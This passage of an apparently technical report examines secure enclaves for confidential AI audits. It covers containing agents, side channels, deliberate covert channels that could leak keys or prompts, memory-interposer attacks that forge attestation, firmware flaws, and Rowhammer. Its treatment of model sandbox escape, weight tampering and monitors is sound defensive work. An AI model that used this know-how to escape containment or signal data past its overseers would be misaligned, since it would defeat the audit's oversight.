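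Running the agent outside the enclave is easiest for the overseer. The overseer can keep the agent's weights on its own hardware and let a human expert watch the investigation. However, every measurement must leave the enclave before the agent can study it. If the developer allowed 13 GB of activations to leave for each conversation, the overseer could keep them forever and analyze them later with better methods. If the developer allowed only a few numbers per test, the agent could do little more than black-box work. This arrangement suits an agent that asks questions in plain text and occasionally requests a probe's score.

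Two enclaves look best when the developer and the overseer don't trust each other. A single enclave would be reasonable for a first trial with an open-weight model, because a fault would expose nothing valuable.

### Secrecy and containment

An enclave protects its contents from the host, but it doesn't stop a program inside from harming outside systems. If the virtual machine has an internet connection, the program can attack another company's computers, and the processor will keep the program's memory secret during the attack.

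The protection also hides an attack from people who might stop it. The operator of an ordinary server can list the running programs, read their memory and search their logs. With an enclave, the operator sees only how much encrypted traffic goes in and out, when, and where it goes. Evidence may also be lost at shutdown, when the keys to the machine's memory disappear. METR and Redwood Research, who couldn't query the model behind the Hugging Face break-in, would have had even less evidence if the model had run in an enclave that kept no logs.

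Containment matters for audits because overseers will want to test the behavior that makes it necessary. A target model that only answers prompts can't reach a network by itself, but an agent that writes and runs code might, and so might a target given hacking tools for a cybersecurity test. Chip makers have separately started to work on containment. *Nvidia launches new AI safety program* (Hale, 2026) reports on an NVIDIA program of hardware and software safeguards meant to stop models from escaping their sandboxes.

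The two sides can contain the enclave without weakening its secrecy. The virtual machines should have no network connection except to each other and to the egress gate. The host operator can enforce the same rule from outside with a firewall, which can filter traffic by destination without reading its contents. The operator can also cap the total traffic, so that a bug in the gate can't release terabytes of weights before someone notices.

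MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording network traffic with taps and examining samples of it on machines with no outside connection. It assigns the most sensitive jobs, such as comparing hashes and controlling which information gets through, to small trusted components. A tap on the enclave's one outgoing cable would record only encrypted data. If the enclave gave the decryption key to a reviewer both sides trust, the reviewer could examine the recorded traffic after an incident.

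Someone also has to watch what happens inside the enclave, but the overseer won't want the developer's monitors to read its tests, and the developer won't want the overseer's monitors to read its weights. A monitor approved by both sides could run inside the enclave, check for forbidden actions such as an attempt to open a network connection, and send both sides a fixed alarm that reveals nothing else. The host could then cut the power. Because a false alarm could lose unsaved work from a long audit, the agent should save its notes regularly in encrypted form.

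### Whether tampering would stop the machine

Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would halt if the model inside tampered with its weights or sandbox, but current enclaves don't work this way.

An AMD processor doesn't recalculate the launch digest when a program later changes the virtual machine's memory. Trask and colleagues note that an administrator who logs in could change the code after the enclave has sent out its signed hash. A model that got the same access could do the same, and a new attestation report would still show the original digest.

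The result depends on what the model changes:

- **Weights in GPU memory.** The GPU's report covers its firmware and settings, so altered weights wouldn't affect it.
- **Files on disk.** If the measured software checks each file against a stored hash, a changed file causes an error the next time a program reads it. A copy already loaded in memory keeps running.
- **The sandbox.** A model that escapes by exploiting the operating system may gain control of the software that does the checking.

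Intel's TDX has registers that hold a record software can add to after launch but not erase. The registers help only if honest software reports each change. An attacker who has taken over the operating system can stop reporting changes.

A hash mismatch wouldn't stop the machine either, because the party comparing them is usually somewhere else. Someone would have to keep requesting reports and be able to shut the machine down when one was wrong or missing.

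Engineers could build part of what Trask and colleagues imagine. A monitor that the model can't reach could hash the weights repeatedly and stop the virtual machine if they changed. For GLM-5.1 at one byte per parameter, copying 744 GB back to the processor at 11 GB per second would take more than a minute per check, so it would be better to compute the hashes on the GPUs. The monitor could also send the model a few secret prompts and compare the token probabilities with earlier ones, but this would miss a change that affected only topics the prompts don't cover.

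Keeping the model's tools away from its weights would be simpler. In a cybersecurity test, the target model could write its commands in one enclave while a separate virtual machine, with no weights and no network connection, carried them out. If the target successfully attacked that virtual machine, it would gain control of its test environment but no way to change itself.

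## What leaks while the encryption holds

An observer who can't decrypt anything can still measure how much data moves through a machine, when it moves, how long each computation takes and how much power the chips use. Security researchers call these leaks side channels. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) report in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* that attackers have used them to extract models' architectures, weights and inputs from AI hardware.

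According to *CloakLM*, earlier researchers reconstructed an entire neural network by recording the unencrypted traffic between a processor and its GPU. Confidential mode prevents this leak by encrypting the traffic, but an observer can still see its size and timing.

The table lists what might leak during an audit, from the most valuable to the least.

| Secret | Whom a leak would hurt | What an observer would probably need |
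|---|---|---|
| The weights | Developer | Tiny variations in the chip's power use or radio emissions, recorded over a huge number of runs |
| The architecture and size | Developer | Sizes and times of data transfers |
| The prompts and answers | Overseer | The processor's memory accesses for the text, or timing alone for the length |
| Which test ran | Overseer | The pattern of activity during the audit |

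The developer has the most to lose from leaks if a cloud company runs the host. If the developer runs the host, it already has the weights and the architecture, so the leaks mainly threaten the overseer's tests.

### What the host can see on an H100

Gu and colleagues took the position of a hostile host and looked for leaks on an H100 with confidential mode on. They found several in the messages that NVIDIA's driver exchanges with the GPU.

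The driver encrypts the contents of each command it sends to the GSP, the processor that manages the GPU, but not the header. The header shows how many queue slots the command takes up, which can be enough to identify the type of a longer command. The host can also change the markers that determine which command the GPU reads next. Gu and colleagues warn that this might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. They don't report carrying out such an attack, and the message counts that protect against replayed data should limit the damage.

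The commands that wipe GPU memory are signed, so the host can't alter them, but they aren't encrypted, so the host can see when the GPU is wiping memory. The signal that a wipe has finished is unprotected, so the host could fake it. If the target model and the auditing agent shared a virtual machine, a false signal might give one of them memory that still held the other's data, though nobody has demonstrated this.

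A host that watched the commands could also use their timing to tell large transfers from small ones. Gu and colleagues timed 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GSP and found that those of 8 to 256 bytes took about equally long, but those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. This leak is minor because these transfers don't carry the model's weights.

Gu and colleagues couldn't assess NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software, which carries the weights, prompts and activations, as well as the settings for each GPU operation, including its dimensions. If NVIDIA left those settings unprotected, the host could work out much of the model's architecture. The researchers expect the software to encrypt the settings but couldn't confirm that it does.

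Even perfect encryption on this path would not hide the size of each transfer. The host could estimate the model's size from the amount of data copied at startup. If an agent copied one layer's activations for one token in a 16,384-byte transfer, the host could guess that the layer outputs 8,192 two-byte numbers.

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA's security team, but NVIDIA doesn't appear to have responded publicly. The researchers recommend encrypting the headers and either making commands take a constant time or adding random delays. An audit team couldn't easily make these changes itself, because the GPU's firmware is also secret. In their conference slides, the researchers write that confidential mode "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it", which seems fair for the parts they could examine.

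### What the processor reveals about the prompts

The CPU usually converts each prompt into tokens before sending it to the GPU, by looking up pieces of text in a table. An observer who could track which parts of the table the CPU reads might reconstruct some of the prompt, which would hurt the overseer far more than a leaked command header would.

*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) lists this risk as a limitation of its own system. It notes that attestation identifies the software but doesn't limit what leaks through timing or traffic. It cites published attacks on Intel TDX in which a hostile host counts the instructions a program executes, pauses it after each instruction or watches the processor's caches. Such attacks could reveal the number of network packets or the pattern of token lookups, though the paper doesn't demonstrate recovering a prompt.

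Researchers know even less about leaks from the model itself. *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a May 2026 survey, says that nobody has systematically studied side channels from attention, the key-value cache, or speculative decoding inside enclaves. An overseer with very sensitive prompts should therefore ask an independent team to attack the processor's part of the enclave before the audit.

### Neighbors on the same machine

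Other customers can sometimes spy on a program if their own programs run on the same server. They have less access than the host operator, but researchers have tested attacks by customers more thoroughly than attacks by operators.

*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed that an ordinary user on one GPU can learn about a model running on another. The two GPUs share a memory controller, the circuit that handles access to the server's main memory. The user repeatedly times their own reads from that memory. These reads slow down slightly when the other GPU writes a lot of data there.

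The researchers used professional graphics cards (the RTX 6000 Ada, RTX PRO 5000 and RTX PRO 6000), not the H100 or B300, and ran ordinary processes and containers without confidential mode. They recovered two things:

- **The length of each answer.** The estimates correlated with the true lengths at 0.99 when the spy could tell where each answer began and ended. It could do so in only six of nine runs on the three larger models. When models decided for themselves when to stop, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80.
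- **Whether the model refused.** Refusals are often short, so a short answer suggests one. Averaged over refusals and answers, the spy was right 95.5% of the time on one small model and 65% and 82% of the time in two runs on a larger one. It learned nothing from Mistral-7B, which rarely refused the dangerous prompts.

Refusals matter in a safety audit because a test of dangerous requests is largely a count of how often the model refuses. But the attack worked only when part of the model was stored in main memory, which made the GPU write there constantly. A standard vLLM setup that kept only the key-value cache in main memory leaked nothing measurable.

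An audit that reads activations could produce similar traffic. The 80-layer recording described earlier would send about 66 MB per second from the GPU to the processor for one conversation, or 2.1 GB per second for 32 at once. On one server, Song and colleagues saw no leak below an average of about 2 GB per second, so a large white-box audit might just exceed that. The signal grows with the number of different memory pages the GPU touches, and a bounce buffer probably reuses a small set of pages, so confidential mode may weaken it. Someone should test whether such an audit leaks on a confidential B300.

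In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) attacked NVIDIA's GH200, a data-center chip that joins a Grace processor to a Hopper GPU. They used a feature that lets several customers share one GPU. The chip counts how often the GPU uses each region of main memory and moves heavily used regions into GPU memory. The customers share these counters and the driver that handles the moves, so an attacker can time its own moves to learn what another customer is doing. The attacker could tell language models apart with roughly 90% accuracy and estimate the number of tokens processed to within 4.6 on average.

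The customers in this experiment ran containers with a shared driver, not confidential virtual machines. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that in NVIDIA's confidential setups, each GPU belongs to one virtual machine, which runs its own driver. The attack therefore wouldn't apply directly to an audit. NVIDIA told the researchers that it didn't consider the leak a security issue, because the information was coarse and customers who don't trust each other don't share NVLink. The researchers correctly replied that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink connection. NVIDIA's point about coarse information is stronger, although a token count can still reveal something about a secret test.

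NVLink can also leak information. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) studied the P100 and V100, data-center GPUs that predate confidential mode. A spy program on one GPU read counters that record NVLink traffic and identified, with about 98% accuracy, which of 18 programs was running on another GPU. On Google Cloud, a spy could use the counters to recognize which 3D character a neighbor in a separate virtual machine was drawing. Transfers also slowed when the spy and its target used the same link, but this timing leak worked only inside one virtual machine.

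Confidential mode disables performance counters, which should stop the attack that relies on them. It is still unknown whether timing leaks information on Blackwell. Encryption hides the contents of NVLink traffic but not its volume, and *The Serialized Bridge* confirms that separate confidential tenants on a B300 server share the same switches. Zhang and colleagues didn't test switches. A researcher could run two confidential partitions at the same time and measure whether heavy traffic in one slows the other.

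### Radio emissions and power use

A chip's power use changes slightly with the numbers it processes, and the changing currents emit weak radio waves. Encrypting the links doesn't prevent this, because the GPU computes on decrypted data.

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted weights from such emissions at close range. They placed a probe directly above the exposed chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for devices such as robots, and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer image network. This typically took about 100,000 recordings, and they had to choose some of the inputs. Combining several signals from each recording reduced the number to about 10,000 in one example.

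They also tested an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, running a language model with one billion parameters. With an antenna near the card, they could count the tokens the model generated. They tried to identify single weights from one meter away, through glass. They assumed that an attacker already knew the seven neighboring weights, which left 5,106 possible values for the eighth. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for a third.

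Horvath and colleagues say this long-range attack isn't practical yet. Neither experiment used confidential mode or a data-center GPU, so neither shows what an attacker could recover from an H100 or B300. The token count result is more worrying for an overseer because counting tokens requires much less precision than reading weights. The researchers say metal shielding would block the long-range signal, but it would do little against someone who can put a probe on the chip.

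Confidential mode hides detailed readings from the GPU, but the host operator can still measure the server's power use at the socket. At a minimum, the operator could probably see when the GPUs were busy and when they were waiting.

### Signals sent on purpose

A program inside the enclave could also leak data deliberately, by doing extra work to signal a one and pausing to signal a zero. Researchers call this a covert channel. The egress gate would miss the signal because it checks messages, not how busy the machine is.

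Song and colleagues sent 20 bits per second between two GPUs with almost no errors, and Nazaraliyev and colleagues reached about 8,500 bits per second on the GH200. Sending the 744 GB of weights in GLM-5.1 would take 22 years even at the faster rate, but sending a 256-bit decryption key would take 13 seconds at the slower rate. A host operator with a copy of the encrypted weights could then decrypt them. The auditing agent should therefore never be able to read the key, and the enclave should erase it as soon as the weights have loaded.

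The overseer's prompts are at greater risk. If each token takes 17 bits to identify, a 500-token prompt contains 8,500 bits, which would take about seven minutes to send at the slower rate and one second at the faster one. The developer's serving code receives every prompt, and a developer that also runs the host controls both ends of the channel. The allowlist designed for the Gemini trial wouldn't stop this, because a program can keep a GPU busy with just extra arithmetic.

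These speeds come from machines without confidential mode. A host could probably reach higher speeds than a neighbor, because it can watch the encrypted traffic directly instead of inferring it from slower memory reads. Reviewing the developer's code is the best protection, and reviewers should look for unexplained delays as well as network connections.

### Why an interactive audit leaks more

In a batch test, the overseer uploads its encrypted prompts all at once. The enclave runs many of them together and returns a single result at the end. The host sees one upload, a long period of steady activity and one message leaving.

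When an agent runs the audit, the host can see when each exchange starts, how long it lasts, and how the agent reacts. Suppose the agent sends 400 short prompts while copying activations, then starts a long series of conversations without copying any. The host could guess that the agent had finished measuring something and begun to use the results. If the agent then kept returning to one kind of task, a developer running the host might realize that the agent had found a problem, days before any findings left the enclave.

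With $n$ exchanges and $k$ patterns that the host can tell apart, the host learns at most

$$n \log_2 k$$

bits. If it can sort answers into 32 lengths, each answer gives it up to five bits, and 1,000 answers give it up to 5,000.

The lengths of the model's answers aren't enough to reconstruct the prompts, but they could let the developer identify a test it already knows. The developer can run public benchmarks on its own copy of the model and compare the answer lengths with those from the audit. In the best case for the developer, four answers would give it 20 bits of information, enough to pick one test out of a million. Random variation in the answers would make this harder, and the developer couldn't identify a completely new test this way.

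None of the experiments above compared the two kinds of audit. An audit team could do this with an open model by giving one group the host's view of the machine and asking it to guess what the agent was investigating.

### Hiding the pattern, and what it costs

Renting the whole server prevents other customers from spying on the audit, but it means paying for eight GPUs even if the audit needs only four. Song and colleagues found a cheaper defense against their own attack: putting customers on different memory controllers. A busy customer on the same controller slowed the spy's reads by 336 nanoseconds, while one on a different controller slowed them by 0.3. Neither measure protects against spying by the host's own software. In one of their tests, a program on the processor could also detect a GPU's activity.

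Padding short messages with meaningless data until all messages are the same size adds very little network traffic, because a 2,000-token answer takes up only a few kilobytes. Hiding how long the GPU works takes much more computation. If answers average 500 tokens and the longest has 2,000, the model would have to keep generating unused tokens until every answer reached 2,000, which is about four times as much work. Rounding answers up to 500, 1,000 or 2,000 tokens would take less work but reveal up to 1.6 bits of information about each answer's length.

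Song and colleagues tested padding as a defense against their memory attack. When the target program always used at least 256 MiB of main memory, the attack's accuracy fell from 96% to 47%, no better than guessing. They didn't measure how much padding slowed real workloads. *CloakLM* also shapes the traffic between processor and GPU, but it is designed to make theft harder rather than to guarantee secrecy.

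**Sending data at a fixed rate.** An agent could hide from the host which layers it was studying by recording every layer all the time. For one conversation, the 66 MB per second would use less than 1% of a link that carries 11 GB per second. For 32 conversations, it would use about 19%, and the extra traffic might help a neighbor using Song and colleagues' method. Running the agent's probes on the target's GPUs would avoid most of this traffic, but the small results would also have to leave at a steady rate.

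The agent could delay its output to fit a fixed schedule, working in rounds of 64 prompts sent every ten minutes and filling any empty places with dummy prompts. The host would then see the same pattern whether or not the agent had found something. An investigation of 200 rounds would take 33 hours, compared with under seven if each round needed only two minutes and the agent didn't wait between rounds. The agent should also send its final report at a time agreed in advance, because finishing early would suggest that it had found what it was looking for.

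**Avoiding the GPU.** A CPU can run a small model entirely inside its own enclave, so there is no bounce buffer to watch. *Bilateral Protection* did this with an eight-billion-parameter model, but a confidential GPU handled about 37 times as many requests. Using only the CPU might suit a small program that grades answers, but not a frontier target model.

Sending prompts in rounds looks like the best tradeoff when the developer runs the host. Rounds hide the agent's reactions, and large groups of prompts also reduce the slowdown from confidential mode. Padding every answer to full length makes sense only if the length would reveal the test, as it might in a test that counts refusals.

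## Physical attacks, memory faults and who can touch the machine

Someone who can open a server can attack it in ways that Intel and AMD don't try to prevent. In 2025, researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to steal the key an Intel processor uses to sign its attestation reports. An attacker with that key can make an ordinary machine pass for a sealed enclave. Both sides of an audit therefore need to know who owns the building and who can get into the server room.

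### Three places to put the machine

Pour Demain's *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes three ways to deploy an audit enclave, each distributing trust differently, so that more developers will agree to take part. Where the enclave is located affects trust because whoever controls a building can usually reach the hardware in it.

| Site | Who could reach the hardware | What they could gain |
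|---|---|---|
| The developer's data center | The developer's staff | The overseer's probes, and the ability to fake the audit |
| A commercial cloud | The cloud company's staff, or a government that can compel the company | The weights and the probes |
| A neutral or jointly guarded facility | The site's staff, visitors from either side, or the local government | The weights and the probes |

A developer hosting the machine in its own data center already has the weights, but it might want to steal the overseer's probes so that it could train its next model to pass them. It might also forge an attestation report to make the overseer think the agreed model was running when the machine held a better-behaved substitute. Most developers would probably prefer this site because the overseer's staff never get near the weights.

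In a commercial cloud, a dishonest technician could try to steal both sides' secrets. Large cloud companies are good at keeping intruders out. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, which uses enclaves, describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centers. Attaching a device to a server there would probably involve several people, any of whom might reveal the plan.

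A government could gain access more quietly. According to the post, the US government issued over 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which forbid a company from telling its customer about the demand. These letters are used to obtain records, so a government would probably need a different order to access a running machine, though that order could also be secret.

Some cloud companies also develop frontier models. The Gemini test that OpenMined managed ran in enclaves on Google's cloud, so the risk of physical attack was the same as in the developer's own data center. When another developer rents servers from Google, a competitor's staff can physically reach the machine that holds that developer's weights.

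A neutral facility could keep either side from opening the server alone, but the weights would have to leave the developer's premises. A jointly guarded cage inside the developer's data center would let the weights stay on site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also keeps the model with the developer in its plan for secure evaluations.

The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, concludes that the technology is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted attacks. It advises customers who fear such attacks to choose a provider they trust, or to use their own hardware and guard it. That works for a company protecting its own data, but in an audit, if one side owns and guards the hardware, the other has to worry about attacks by that side.

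### Devices that tap the memory

An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a server's memory module and its slot on the main board, where it can record or alter the signals between the module and the processor. Researchers published three attacks using interposers in the fall of 2025. Two of them first targeted SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting individual programs. SGX still matters for audits because TDX relies on an SGX enclave to sign its attestation reports.

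| Attack | Equipment cost | Processors affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Third-generation Intel Xeon with DDR4 memory | A key for signing SGX attestation reports |
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Third-generation Intel Xeon with DDR4 memory, and AMD servers | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Fourth- and fifth-generation Intel Xeon, Xeon 6 and AMD Zen 5, all with DDR5 memory | A key that vouches for SGX and TDX reports, and signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |

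According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, WireTap only records memory traffic, using a device that attackers can build from secondhand electronics. Battering RAM changes the signals to gain access to protected memory. The researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham who built it warn that maintenance staff or a government surveillance program could install the device without leaving a trace.

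TEE.fail matters most for audits, because it affects the newer DDR5 servers that support TDX. Earlier researchers had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that a hobbyist could build it for under $1,000. They took the key from a fully patched Intel machine with the highest trust rating. The Ritual employee says TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, compared with under 45 for WireTap.

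Both recording attacks exploit a choice that chip makers made to protect more memory. Intel's earlier enclaves on PCs covered at most 512 MB. To cover up to 1 TB, Intel switched to a simpler method that encrypts data $P$ at memory address $a$ as

$$C = E_K(a, P)$$

with nothing that changes between one write and the next. If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the encrypted data is identical both times. (The encryption between the processor and the GPU avoids this by using a new number for every message.) An observer can't decrypt the memory directly, but repeated values can reveal a secret key when software uses it.

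AMD's newest processors hide the encrypted data from the host's software, but a device on the memory connection can still read it. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from a standard encryption library running in an AMD confidential virtual machine. Unmitigated Risk writes in a timeline that TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from both Intel and AMD, but the researchers report extracting only Intel's. The AMD result is still bad for an audit because the virtual machine uses a similar signing key to identify itself on encrypted connections.

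The same timeline lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by watching for patterns in encrypted memory. In an audit on confidential GPUs, the weights only pass through the processor's memory on their way to the GPU, so an attacker would have much less to watch.

The chip makers consider physical attacks of this kind out of scope. Intel (2025) declined to add WireTap and Battering RAM to the public list of vulnerabilities, and it kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* takes the same position on a report from the Battering RAM team.

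Intel recommends an integrity mode, available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It wouldn't stop a device that only reads memory traffic, because the device changes nothing an integrity check could detect. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't replace the encryption method, so the weakness will last as long as the processors do.

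NVIDIA's white paper includes attacks that use devices on the memory bus among the basic physical attacks that its system should resist. But the processor has to protect that bus, and Intel and AMD promise no protection against such devices. A developer that relied only on NVIDIA's description would overestimate how safe its weights were.

### How a stolen processor key defeats the GPU's protection

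None of the three attacks broke an NVIDIA GPU. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) describes TEE.fail as defeating protections from all three chip makers, which is true of the result but could mislead readers about how the attack worked. Chuang and colleagues stole a key from the processor, then ran programs without enclave protection and passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a genuine report from a GPU in another computer.

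The GPU's report shows that a real GPU is in confidential mode, but not who controls it. The verifier learns that from the processor's report, whose signed field $D$ ties the virtual machine's public key to evidence that can include the GPU's report. If the processor's key is safe, only software in a confidential virtual machine can get a signature on $D$. Someone who has stolen the key can sign any $D$, and so pair their own public key with another machine's GPU report. A nonce doesn't prevent this, because the real GPU can supply a fresh report on request.

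The developer's key service would then receive two valid reports and send an unprotected machine the key to the weights. Putting a real confidential GPU in that machine wouldn't help, because the software that controls a GPU can copy out whatever the GPU holds. Gu and colleagues add that many known attacks on GPUs, such as code injection, require the attacker to share direct access to the GPU with the victim. An attacker who controls the virtual machine has that access.

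An attacker could buy a server, extract its key in a private lab and use it to fool any verifier that accepts every genuine Intel processor, without touching the audit machine. According to the Ritual employee, TEE.fail forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it still received Intel's highest rating. Even if the audit machine is well guarded, the two sides could therefore send their secrets to an attacker's machine unless they also check that the report comes from the guarded server.

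### Flaws that a firmware update can fix

A host operator can also attack an enclave with software alone. One of the most serious recent flaws is Fabricked, which affects AMD's SEV-SNP. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that a malicious host without physical access could exploit how the processor sets up memory routing at startup. The attack succeeded every time, giving the researchers full access to a confidential virtual machine's memory and letting them forge its attestation reports.

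AMD has fixed several other flaws. The server maker Thomas-Krenn describes two from fall 2025 in *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020* and *Security Advisories for AMD-SB-3029*. AMD describes two more in *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* and *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

| Flaw in SEV-SNP | Access needed | Possible effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak access control at startup | Administrator | Alteration of protected memory | Firmware updates |
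| Reuse of another virtual machine's address records | Administrator | Alteration of protected data | Microcode or firmware update |
| Stack corruption | Control of the hypervisor | Corruption of a running virtual machine | Mitigations from AMD |
| Code execution on the security processor | Physical access | Attacker's code running in a trusted part of the chip | Firmware updates from December 2025 |

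AMD fixed the security-processor flaw even though exploiting it requires physical access and the flaw is officially out of scope. So it will sometimes go beyond its stated threat model when firmware can solve the problem. In February, AMD (2026) disclosed another firmware flaw, with a severity score of 4.6 out of 10, that could partly expose confidential data.

Intel's TDX has had flaws too. Unmitigated Risk lists TDXdown and Heckler, both from 2024. TDXdown let a host follow a protected program's progress in fine detail, and Intel updated TDX's own software in response. Heckler used false interrupts (signals that make a processor stop and deal with an event), and Linux developers changed the kernel to block it. AMD's *TDXRay* describes newer tools that trace which memory a TDX virtual machine uses. AMD considers leaks of this kind out of scope for its own processors and leaves programmers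 to guard against them.

A fix protects an audit only if the verifier turns away machines that don't have it. Attestation reports include the version numbers of the processor's firmware and microcode. If component $i$ has version $v_i$ and the oldest safe version is $m_i$, the verifier should release a key only when

$$v_i \ge m_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

AMD's attestation reports also include separate bits for some fixes, so the verifier can require these bits as well as the version numbers. AMD's bulletin on the security processor lists a "platform info bit", and Thomas-Krenn lists a "mitigation vector bit" for the November flaw.

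An attacker who can forge reports, as with Fabricked, could also fake the version number, so it is safer to read the version from AMD's certificate, as Meta's app does.

The list of minimum versions also has to be current. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, written during a MIRI fellowship, Gloria Z recommends treating older versions as insecure as soon as a patch for a vulnerability comes out. For an audit lasting several days, the two sides should agree beforehand what to do if someone publishes a serious flaw partway through. The cautious choice is to stop the machine, update it and repeat the attestation before loading the weights again. That would take about a day, a small delay compared with the risk of leaving a frontier model on a machine with a publicly known flaw.

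### Errors in GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as a tiny electric charge, and repeatedly accessing one row of cells can disturb the charge in the row next to it. A Rowhammer attack uses this effect to cause errors. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated GPUHammer, the first such attack on an NVIDIA GPU. They changed bits in the GDDR6 memory of an RTX A6000, a workstation card, and showed that a single changed bit could ruin an image-recognition model's accuracy. They found no errors on an A100, a data-center GPU with high-bandwidth memory.

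NVIDIA recommended turning on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the hardware can detect and repair small errors. In September, Amir (2026) reported in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* that GPUThor, a new attack that threatens NVIDIA's workstation GPUs, casts doubt on that advice.

There seems to be no published Rowhammer test of a data-center GPU in confidential mode. The H100, H200, B200 and B300 all use high-bandwidth memory, so results from workstation cards with GDDR memory may not apply to them. The RTX PRO 6000 deserves more caution because it supports confidential mode but uses GDDR memory. Changing one encrypted bit would probably scramble a whole block of data, so its memory encryption might make an attack harder to control, but the model could still malfunction.

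The attacker would normally need to run a program on the GPU, which confidential mode prevents the host operator from doing. An attack is more likely to come from the two sides' own programs. If the auditing agent shared a GPU with the target model, code on the agent's side might damage the target's weights and make the target look more dangerous, or the developer's code might corrupt the agent's probes. Giving the agent and the target separate GPUs would prevent direct interference. The enclave could also check the weights' hash again before releasing an important finding, in case the weights had been changed accidentally or deliberately.

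### Guards, seals and lists of approved machines

Guards and cameras work best against people who don't run the building. Gloria Z, the MIRI fellow, accepts that cameras and locked cages ordinarily help deter a rogue employee, but points out that the audited party would have the chips under an international treaty. Gloria Z considers stealing keys through the memory connection relatively easy in that setting. Camera footage that goes only to the developer's security office wouldn't reassure an overseer.

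Both sides could guard the cage together. Posting one person from each side outside it around the clock for a five-day audit would take 240 person-hours, which would cost little compared with the value of the weights. They could also fit two locks, with each side holding the key to one, and send the camera feed to both sides.

Tamper-evident seals are cheaper, but they protect the overseer better than the developer. An overseer who finds a broken seal has to throw out the audit's result and write new probes, which is tolerable, but a developer can't get stolen weights back. If the TEE.fail attack takes 15 minutes, daily inspections leave a gap nearly a hundred times that long. Seals are therefore a reasonable safeguard for an overseer whose audit runs in the developer's data center. A developer whose weights are in someone else's building needs guards who can intervene, or a case that shuts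 down the server and erases its keys when someone opens it.

Before the audit, both sides should inspect the server for anything between the processor and its memory. They should seal the server as soon as they have checked it, because an inspection may find no trace of a device like KU Leuven's once someone has removed it.

Random selection could help protect against tampering during delivery. Suppose the two sides order five identical servers, choose one at random for the audit and take the other four apart. If someone has tampered with one of the five, that server has a 20% chance of being used in the audit. Servers with eight GPUs are too expensive to treat this way often, but the two sides could apply the method to the main boards and processors alone.

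A list of approved machines guards against keys stolen from other machines. Chuang and colleagues recommend letting users name the individual processors they trust and withhold secrets from all others. Several projects moved in this direction after the 2025 attacks. BuilderNet, a Flashbots system, was one of TEE.fail's targets. Flashbots replied that the researchers had attacked a test copy in a lab and that the production system restricts who can operate it to avoid physical attacks.

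Public versions of such lists are still immature. The Ritual employee explains that a report from a TDX machine in Google's cloud contained no Google signature showing where the machine was, so anyone could run Google's published firmware at home and get a report that looked the same. Microsoft's Azure signs a statement that a machine is in its cloud, though customers can't fully check the Microsoft software underneath.

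Two projects aim to make location easier to verify:

- **Platform Ownership Endorsement.** Intel's standard lets the operator of a processor sign a statement that it controls that particular chip. The tools hadn't shipped when the forum post appeared, and AMD had announced no equivalent.
- **Proof of Cloud.** In this project, human witnesses confirm that a machine is under a particular provider's control. Its planned public register wasn't yet searchable.

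An audit can do without either, because it involves only a few machines, and each side can record those machines' chips on its own list at the joint inspection. On an Intel server, the two sides could first do a factory reset together. The reset gives the platform a new identity, so a report forged under the old identity would not match the list.

The list can't protect against an attack on an approved machine, which is the main danger when the developer hosts the audit. In that case, the best combination seems to be a cage that both sides guard, seals on the server, and a list containing only that server. The overseer could then rule out most forged reports, and the weights would stay in the developer's building.

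Agreements between rival governments may need stronger hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests building tamper-evident and tamper-proof features into AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in June 2025 that secure evaluations in enclaves were one to four years away. It warned that these evaluations might require new chips, because it was unclear how well current ones would withstand a determined attacker. Attacks published that fall showed that the processor's memory, at least, would not withstand such an attacker for long.

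## Who has to trust the chip makers

Guards and seals can keep people away from a server, but they don't protect an audit from the companies that made the server's chips, which are NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD. Even an honest vendor could do harm, because a government might force it to cooperate or a thief might steal its signing keys.

### What a vendor could do

Each vendor fuses secret keys into its chips and signs the firmware they run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this for NVIDIA. The table lists what a vendor, or anyone with its keys, could do.

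| Action | Effect | Could an outsider tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Certify a key that isn't inside a real chip | An ordinary computer passes for a confidential processor or GPU | Not from the attestation report alone |
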